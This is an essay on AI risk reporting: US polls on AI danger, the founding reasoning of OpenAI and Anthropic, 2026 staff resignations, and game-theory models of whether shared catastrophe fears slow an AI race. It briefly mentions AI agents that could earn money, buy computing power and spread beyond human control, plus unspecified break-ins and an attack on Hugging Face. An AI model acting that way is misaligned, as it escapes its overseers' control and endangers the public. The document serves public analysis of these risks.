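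Even so, 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 76% of Democrats. Rutgers found that 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation, so the parties differ less over policy than over how dangerous AI is.

Attention is harder to track. The news spread widely, with 69% of people following the calls for a slowdown, but there is no earlier figure to compare that with. People who follow AI news may also be thinking about something other than rogue agents. Roughly eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press but said the main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks.

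### Slower, but ahead of China

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on September 16–18. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports two seemingly conflicting views: people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and most thought the United States needed to develop AI and to do it faster than China.

Some of the conflict may be between different people. If 60% of a sample hold one view and 60% hold another, as few as 20% might hold both (60 + 60 − 100). But one person can also hold both views consistently, because a country that is ahead can slow down and stay ahead, and it can slow down further if its rival does too. Amodei's proposal rested on the same reasoning.

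People may support both AI safety and staying ahead when nobody makes them choose. When pollsters did force a choice, respondents usually favored safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% considered it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. This question was somewhat lopsided because few people would oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly." Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) is more convincing because its question included the risk that China might take the lead. A majority of voters in April still preferred stricter rules.

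Americans care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* draws on a survey in which people rated the importance of that leadership to the national interest from 0 to 10. These ratings don't show how people would choose between leadership and safety, because a person can give both a 10. When AP-NORC asked about a list of priorities, slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important, compared with eight in ten for human control.

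The preference for safety is weakest among Republicans. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. In the Public First survey, nearly half of Trump voters said the country should not fall behind in AI even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. People in this group could easily see a report of a dangerous capability as a reason for the country to develop AI faster.

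GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment that tested whether talk of a race pushes the public toward one. Researchers told all their American participants that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then randomly chose some to read one of three short articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third paired the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

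The articles mostly had little effect. The call to stay ahead did not noticeably raise support for military AI, and neither warning clearly raised support for working with China. The exception was the article quoting Musk, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. Hawking's version did not reproduce this effect. The Musk result could also be a false positive, because three articles and two policies make six comparisons. At the usual 5% significance threshold, six independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶) even if no article had any effect.

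The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of race talk in general, because all participants, even those who got no article, had read that a race was under way. More usefully, it found almost no correlation (−0.05) between support for military investment and support for cooperation with China. If people saw the two policies as opposites, the correlation would be strongly negative. Americans were already willing to support competing and cooperating at the same time years before the CBS poll.

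### What a single warning does

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The two political scientists chose at random who saw a warning, so they could estimate what people would have thought without it, which a poll taken after a warning cannot show. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

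Reading a handful of headlines with existential warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe only slightly, by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 6% or 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was weaker and could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In one experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but this did not recur in the larger experiment that followed. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. A company that reports a remote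 but enormous danger is therefore unlikely to make the public forget about jobs and misinformation.

Longer texts seem to have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned 97 people before and after they read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, but the evidence for this was weaker, with a ratio of about 37. The result was inconclusive on whether humans will lose control of AI, even though that question was closer to the articles' subject.

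If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it matters, because many risk reports are themselves test results and their publishers want people to trust the testers. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the questions could account for some of the drop. They asked the same question about AI's effect on society both times, which makes that result more reliable.

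In the main part of the same study, which tested writing style, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, as something that thinks and decides. This wording made little or no difference to their opinions. A risk report's content probably matters more than whether it describes an AI system as having "motives."

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the largest shift of any of these studies. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something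 similarly permanent, assuming that nobody outside the companies interfered much.

The average estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, mostly because people chose among seven ranges and the middle answer moved from 40–60% to the next range, 60–80%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

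Those 89 people were also unlike the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They made up about half of the audience, and Soares was the speaker and an author of the study. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. It shows that a talk can change the views of some willing listeners for at least a few minutes.

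Among 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, but the pattern makes sense, because an argument has less effect on people who have already taken it into account. If that explanation is right, new warnings should persuade fewer people as the subject becomes familiar, unless they contain new evidence.

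### From belief to policy

People who think AI is more dangerous tend to want it slowed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from 1,099 American adults to the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements about slowing AI development and statements about risk, such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction."

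Bullock and colleagues found that people who rated the risk 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale supported a slowdown by about 0.8 points more, after adjusting for demographics and trust. The 1.6-point difference is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. People who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher on support for banning advanced AI.

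Trust mattered less. People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of a slowdown (−0.14), and people who trusted the government were more supportive (0.16). The second result is less certain than it looks, because trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown until the researchers adjusted for other attitudes, and two of their three questions about it asked whether governments are able to regulate AI rather than whether people trust them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries including China, India and the United States, found that support for regulation was linked to perceived risk but not to trust in either governments or technology firms.

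Neither survey proves that fear causes the policy preference. People who dislike AI for other reasons may agree with every pessimistic statement and every restriction. Even if the whole link were causal, and the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments raised perceived risk in the AIMS survey by the same fraction of the scale, support for a slowdown would rise by only about 0.2 points out of seven. This estimate converts a rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale to about 0.4 on a seven-point one. One batch of warnings would therefore hardly change what the public wants. Repeated warnings might change it if their effects add up, but nobody has tested that.

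### Which dangers make the news

Most people learn about risk reports from journalists, who choose which dangers to cover. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to sort the harms described in 12,385 news articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 37% of these articles covered economic, social or environmental harms, and 31% covered misuse by malicious people. Only 20% covered failures and dangerous capabilities of AI systems, the category that includes most of the evidence about loss of control.

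Which risks an outlet covers also depends on its politics. American outlets on the right covered misuse most, in 43% of their articles, and this often meant complaints that companies or the government were making AI "woke." They covered economic and environmental harms much less than other outlets did. When they wrote about dangerous systems, they tended to focus on extinction and loss of control, while outlets on the left wrote more about unreliable products and crude safeguards.

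YouGov found that worry about extinction had grown among liberals, whereas these results would suggest growth among conservatives. Evidently, either other things besides coverage shape opinion, or the coverage in 2025 and 2026 was different. The sample also left out paywalled articles and ended well before the break-in, which gave journalists an actual incident to report, when earlier stories of this kind had mostly been about what might happen.

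News outlets also report opinion polls selectively. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, emphasized how closely left and right agreed about the danger to humanity in the Public First survey. It left out a question that IRTAFAX reported, on which nearly half of Trump's voters preferred taking risks to falling behind. A reader of The Blaze could reasonably have concluded that fear of AI had united Americans behind a slowdown, when many of them were just as afraid of losing the race.

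## How people inside AI companies respond to evidence of danger

People who work at AI companies often see evidence of danger before the public does, and they have more ways to respond. They can dismiss it, press for caution from within, or leave and warn others. They can also start their own AI lab, believing that others would build AI anyway and do it worse. This last response affects competition most because it adds a competitor, and it is how both OpenAI and Anthropic began.

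Outright dismissal was easier ten years ago. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called Elon Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" and thought an AI disaster much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts, includes a journalist's message about those remarks. A milder form of dismissal survives at OpenAI and Anthropic, where executives deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. However, more powerful models can also do more harm when they go wrong.

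### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then at the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not." He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a project that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers and give the technology to the world through a nonprofit.

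Altman took AI's arrival as given, so the only open question was who would build it. Over the next months he proposed several reasons to think his own group would do it better than Google. Safety would be "a first-class requirement." Researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which would reduce the temptation to hurry. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

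In its launch announcement that December, which did not mention Google, OpenAI (2015) said the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Being in the lead matters because an institution that trails the field can't decide how the first powerful AI turns out.

The founders also promised to share their research widely. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, partly agreed. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build an unsafe one, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. Musk replied "Yup." The founders were already privately expecting to give up their openness,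 which was one of the things that set them apart from Google.

OpenAI made the competition for researchers fiercer before it had done any research. On launch day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI company, was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers." The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers. By February, Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to achieve something significant within six to nine months. These emails show the companies competing for researchers, but they don't show that AI as a whole advanced faster, since most of the same researchers would otherwise have worked for Google or Facebook.

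### Anthropic and the need for large models

In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers who were worried about safety left and founded Anthropic, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. More computing power makes AI more capable in fairly predictable ways, so systems with enormous effects may arrive within a decade.
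2. Nobody knows how to train such systems to behave well reliably, and competition may push companies or countries to use them anyway.
3. Safety research needs large models, because some dangers may appear only in near-human systems and some safety methods work only at that size.
4. Somebody who puts safety first therefore has to run a company at or near the frontier.

This argument is about where safety research has to happen, while Altman's was about who builds advanced AI first. A company could accept all of it and still stay a little behind the leader. Anthropic did so for a while. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

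Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only people working with such models could prove it, which would make frontier developers a necessary source of risk reports. In the worst case, Anthropic's job would be to sound the alarm. Its disclosures about Mythos fit that plan.

Dario Amodei has since put more weight on Anthropic's influence on other companies. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful developer can lower the risk from everybody's models. Rivals can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they start to match its responsible practices when those practices draw recruits away from them. He calls this the race to the top. He wrote the piece for the public five years after Anthropic was founded, so it is weaker evidence of the founders' original motives than OpenAI's private emails are of its own founders' motives.

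### When joining a race lowers the risk

Being more careful than one's rivals is not enough to make joining worthwhile. Suppose that whoever first builds very powerful AI settles how things turn out. Let *r* be the chance of disaster if a newcomer stays out. If it joins, it has a chance *q* of coming first, and the chance of disaster is then *s*. If a rival comes first instead, the chance is *t*, which may differ from *r* because the newcomer has changed how the rivals behave. Joining lowers the risk when

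*q·s* + (1 − *q*)·*t* < *r*

Suppose *r* is 20% and the newcomer is half as risky, so *s* is 10%. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of coming first, joining helps as long as the rivals' risk stays below 25%. If its chance is only one in ten, the limit drops to about 21%, and making the rivals even slightly hastier cancels the benefit. These numbers are invented, but in general, the less likely a company is to win, the more its effect on safety depends on how it affects the other developers.

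Amodei's race to the top amounts to a claim that *t* is lower than *r*, while critics think *t* is higher. The formula may also understate the risk that newcomers add, because it assumes that only the first powerful system matters. If every such system is an independent chance of disaster, the newcomer's 10% risk and the rivals' 20% combine to 28% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9).

### Would others build it anyway?

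In 2015, Altman had good grounds for thinking that others would build AI even if he didn't. Google and Facebook were spending heavily, and Facebook had offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. But this justifies starting another AI company only if, without it, AI would arrive about as soon and be built by developers who are no more careful. A delay of a few years would be valuable if safety researchers could use the time.

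The belief that AI is unstoppable also helps to make it so. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If each company continues because it expects the others to, each is right about the others, but this doesn't show that AI was unstoppable. Governments can reason the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the United States can't pause because China won't.

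### Is the newcomer safer?

OpenAI's record suggests that founders' intentions are hard to rely on. In 2015 Altman told Musk that the project would "aggressively support all regulation." In September 2026 Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. By then OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit and advertised its freedom from financial obligations, was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $1 trillion. Google might have done worse without OpenAI as a rival, and there is no way to check, but several of the features that were meant to make OpenAI safer did not last.

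In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. According to the Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The research organization GovAI largely accepted this reasoning, noting that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. It was more worried about the example this set for other companies, since many had modeled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's.

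Kaplan again uses the founding argument, this time as a reason not to stop. The argument could justify continuing at any level of danger, because a less careful rival always makes stopping look worse. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that Amodei never explains how the company would find that out.

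Outsiders have little evidence for comparing companies directly. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. That seems low for a company that exists for the sake of safety. But the figure covers a single week and leaves out staff, and without the same figure from OpenAI or Google, outsiders can't tell which company is more careful.

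Outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic's founders. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a skeptical column, points out that ordinary shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. This protects the founders from investors who want them to hurry, but it also means shareholders can't correct the founders if they choose to hurry.

### Does another competitor speed up the rest?

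Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but he thinks its record supports the strategy. He says the company has several times given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission.

Some critics say that Anthropic once promised not to push the frontier at all. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. The claim about that impression is hard to verify, but Anthropic's conduct clearly changed, since by its own account it held Claude back in 2022.

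Commercial pressure now makes it harder for a developer to stay behind its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes from the company's stock market prospectus that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow development unilaterally, although its six-week delay in pretraining is at least a small exception.

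Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic races toward superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) so that it can also lead the race to the top, and this induces rivals to run both races. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how safe the "top" is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate. If he is right, the world gets faster progress toward superintelligence with precautions that won't be enough. He adds that Anthropic could spread the same precautions from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

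Both effects appeared in the fall of 2026. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators the same day, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) describes Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 soon afterward as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Evaluators with limited access are a modest gain to weigh against faster AI development, but a stricter standard could change the balance if rivals actually copied it.

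### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined partly because of its reputation for safety. He resigned on September 8, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. Calcalistech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his explanation of why people who fear AI keep building it. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves."

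Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that pressure to race would eventually force companies to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. His short stay limits what he could have observed, but giving up the shares makes his sincerity easier to believe.

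Two colleagues who had not resigned backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks added that more senior employees were more concerned, though this is one manager's impression rather than a count.

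Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post prompted him to explain why. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He says many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. This is the founders' argument applied to a single job. Benton chose instead to join METR, the outside evaluator, because he doubts that the public will support restraint while it can't see what the companies are doing. He thought that even holding progress at its current pace could be a win.

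OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among the company's critics that week. On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread beyond human control. Unlike Coxon, both kept their influence inside the company, but their warnings did not draw staff away from it.

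### What the companies did next

There is little evidence that either company did anything because of the resignations. OpenAI had already halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and on August 28 it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that Anthropic widened its review to about 481 million transcripts after disclosing its fourth break-in on September 9. It had already found three others, so the search probably began before Coxon left. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the resignation, but he gave other reasons for it.

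A clearer response came at the end of September, when OpenAI held back a new model because it did poorly in safety evaluations. The company was responding to test results rather than to an employee's departure.

### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Skeptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about doom to make their products seem all-powerful, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) notes. Some X users also suspected that Coxon's post was part of an organized campaign for regulation, but ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026) reports that no independent evidence supports this.

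Marketing doesn't explain Coxon's views well, because Coxon gave up Anthropic shares, although Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI. It doesn't explain Hubinger's well either. Benton, whom Hubinger once managed, points out that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. But that history supports the better objection that people join safety teams because they are already worried, so their estimates will probably be higher than those of other researchers.

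Other groups give lower estimates, at least in older surveys. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and the typical answer was 5%. When the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI as the cause, the typical answer was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be likelier than all the ways combined. Small changes in wording can evidently double an estimate. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century, far below Hubinger's figure for a single decade. The survey and the tournament both took place well before the incidents of 2026.

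The study by Saeri and colleagues has the most useful numbers on competition. When its experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, they cut their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, to 7%, and from dangerous capabilities by somewhat less than half, to 12%. They apparently see competition as one of the more fixable problems. However, different experts imagined different precautions, and each rated only the risks in their own area, so the figures for competition came from people who study it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list of risks, competition was not among the five most common choices.

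Saeri and colleagues, like Benton, attribute the danger to developers' incentives. The experts rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to most of the risks and the public as highly to extremely vulnerable, so the companies best placed to prevent the harm would bear less of it than the public would.

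## When belief in a shared danger makes rivals slow down

A bad enough catastrophe would ruin AI developers as well as the public, so even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to slow down if it believes that racing is dangerous. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how its rivals would respond. Economists who modeled this in 2025 and 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions, mostly because they assumed different things about what happens when one company holds back.

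### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms will slow AI development without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its development so far, and the more capable firm sets the frontier.

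The safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, also rises. Its speed *g* is constant and between zero and one, so a firm at full speed advances faster than the threshold. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate *λ* is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet.

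Until a disaster, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate *α* and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate *α* − *β*. They discount future profits at rate *r*. Pacing means both advance at speed *g*, staying exactly at the threshold, so their profits grow more slowly but the firms face no risk of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh find three regions. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, they are:

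| Hazard rate | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing |

### How a report can make pacing worthwhile

Suppose that time is in years, *r* is 0.25, *α* − *β* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5. Two firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold. If both race forever, each firm's expected future profits, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, are worth

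1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) = 1 / (0.05 + *λ*)

If both pace forever, there is no hazard, and each gets

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1 / 0.15 = 6.67

| Hazard rate *λ* | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 6.67 |

At a hazard of 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year, no promise to pace forever would hold. Either firm could break it and get a payoff of at least 10, because it would face the same danger as if both raced, and its rival could be no further ahead than if both raced.

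Now suppose a risk report persuades both firms that the hazard is 0.15. The technology and the market have not changed, but racing is worth half as much as before, while the value of pacing is the same. Both firms would now rather pace together than race together. Their preference switches at a hazard of 0.10, which is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

In the paper, both firms know *λ* and use the same value for it. Treating *λ* as a belief that a report can change is an interpretation. It works only if the report leads both firms to about the same estimate and each knows that the other has changed its estimate.

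The effect is much weaker when firms doubt that the danger is real. Suppose the report leaves both firms thinking the hazard is equally likely to be 0.30 or zero. The average is still 0.15, but racing is worth 2.86 if the danger is real and 20 if it isn't. That averages 11.4, far more than pacing is worth. With these numbers, the firms would prefer to pace only if they were at least about 78% sure the danger was real. A report that leaves open the possibility of no danger may therefore change little, even if it raises the average estimate a lot.

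Faster safety research can also help rivals slow down. If it advanced at a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing would reduce growth by less and would become possible at a hazard of 0.04. Two firms that believed the hazard was 0.05 could then start pacing without any new cause for alarm.

### Why both firms may keep racing

For the next step, *α* and *β* need separate values, say 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows what each firm would get at a hazard of 0.15 if each had to choose one speed and keep it forever. Firm A's value comes first.

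| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 6.67, 6.67 | 2.5, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2.5 | 5, 5 |

This is the same trap as in the two-company table at the start. Pacing is possible in the model only because the firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. A firm that breaks away doesn't get 10, because its rival starts racing as soon as it notices, and both end up with 5. Each firm therefore keeps pacing as long as the other does, for fear of starting a race. (This gets harder if firms can hide what they have built.)

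The threat of a race can keep two firms from speeding up once both have slowed down, but it can't get them to slow down in the first place. If A slows down while B races on, B sets the frontier, so A faces the same danger as before and also loses ground. A's payoff is then 2.5 instead of 5. If each firm expects the other to race, both race. A report that raises the hazard estimate from 0.05 to 0.15 makes it possible for both firms to slow down but doesn't guarantee that they will.

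The companies' statements fit this middle region. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. However, a company that didn't intend to slow down could safely say the same thing.

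A firm that is ahead has more influence because it alone sets the frontier until its rival catches up. If it slows to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.20 in this example, but avoids the hazard. If the hazard is above 0.20, a leader at the threshold gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never slows down. This sets the upper cutoff, above which constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. The lower cutoff is smaller because when both firms slow down, each also benefits from its rival's slower progress.

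Below the upper cutoff, racing from the start and waiting can be almost equally good for the leader. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader that waits for its rival to catch up and then races gets only 1.5% less than one that races from the start.

The firms also have to believe the report early enough. If AI has already passed the safety threshold, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. With the numbers above, two evenly matched firms would accept a wait of at most about 1.3 years at a hazard of 0.15, and about 2.5 years at a hazard of 0.25. If safety research needed longer, they would do better to keep racing and take their profits while they lasted, even though both fully believed the report.

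### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that belief in a shared danger does not slow a race at all. The paper is mainly about the United States and China, but Tan applies the argument to any contest with one big prize and a disaster that would hit everybody.

Two players are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people do. Whoever deploys it first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

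Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so a player comparing leading with following can ignore it, however large it is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe, each player loses 100 in a disaster, deployment costs 10, and the follower gets no share of the value. If AGI is worth 20, the leader can expect 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower −20. Both lose, but the leader loses less, so each wants to be first. In this example, leading beats following whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader can expect a net gain only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose.

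If a report convinces both players that a disaster would mean a loss of 400 instead of 100, the top of the region rises to 112.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5. Deployment becomes a worse idea over a wider range, but the report doesn't make either player wait. For the same reason, Tan expects that even a "warning shot," a serious disaster that humanity survives, would not decisively slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

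This result is about how bad a disaster would be. A report about how likely a disaster is would have some effect even in Tan's formulas, because there is less to gain from rushing to deploy a system that will probably fail. If both players cut their estimate of *π* from 80% to 50%, AGI would have to be worth 20 instead of 12.5 before leading beat following. But the top of the suicide region would also rise, from 37.5 to 120, so the improvement would be small.

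AI development accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about it, which Tan sees as support for the model. This is weak evidence, since companies would also have accelerated if they didn't believe the warnings. After the attack on Hugging Face, the closest thing to a warning shot since then, two companies postponed some training and a third continued its releases, a mixture that neither theory exactly predicts.

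### Why the models disagree

The two models reach different results mainly because of what happens when one player holds back. The shared danger can't explain the difference, because both models include a disaster that ruins everyone. In Tan's comparison, the rival then deploys with the same chance of disaster, so holding back makes nobody safer. The comparison leaves out the case where neither player deploys, which would give each zero instead of −14 or −20. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival can see that a firm is holding back and do the same.

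Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. According to Tan, the results differ because RAND's players choose before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. But that assumption already implies much of Tan's conclusion. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with its rival and certain the rival will always race also races, however great the danger. Tan's paper differs from theirs mainly in treating a rival's racing as a fixed fact rather than a response to one's own.

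The suicide region also depends on Tan's assumption that second place is worth almost nothing. If the follower in the example received 40% of the value, leading would beat following only above 62.5. Deployment would have a positive expected value at the same point, so the region would disappear. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race (2026)* instead proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the race's surplus, that would speed up safety research until the region closed.

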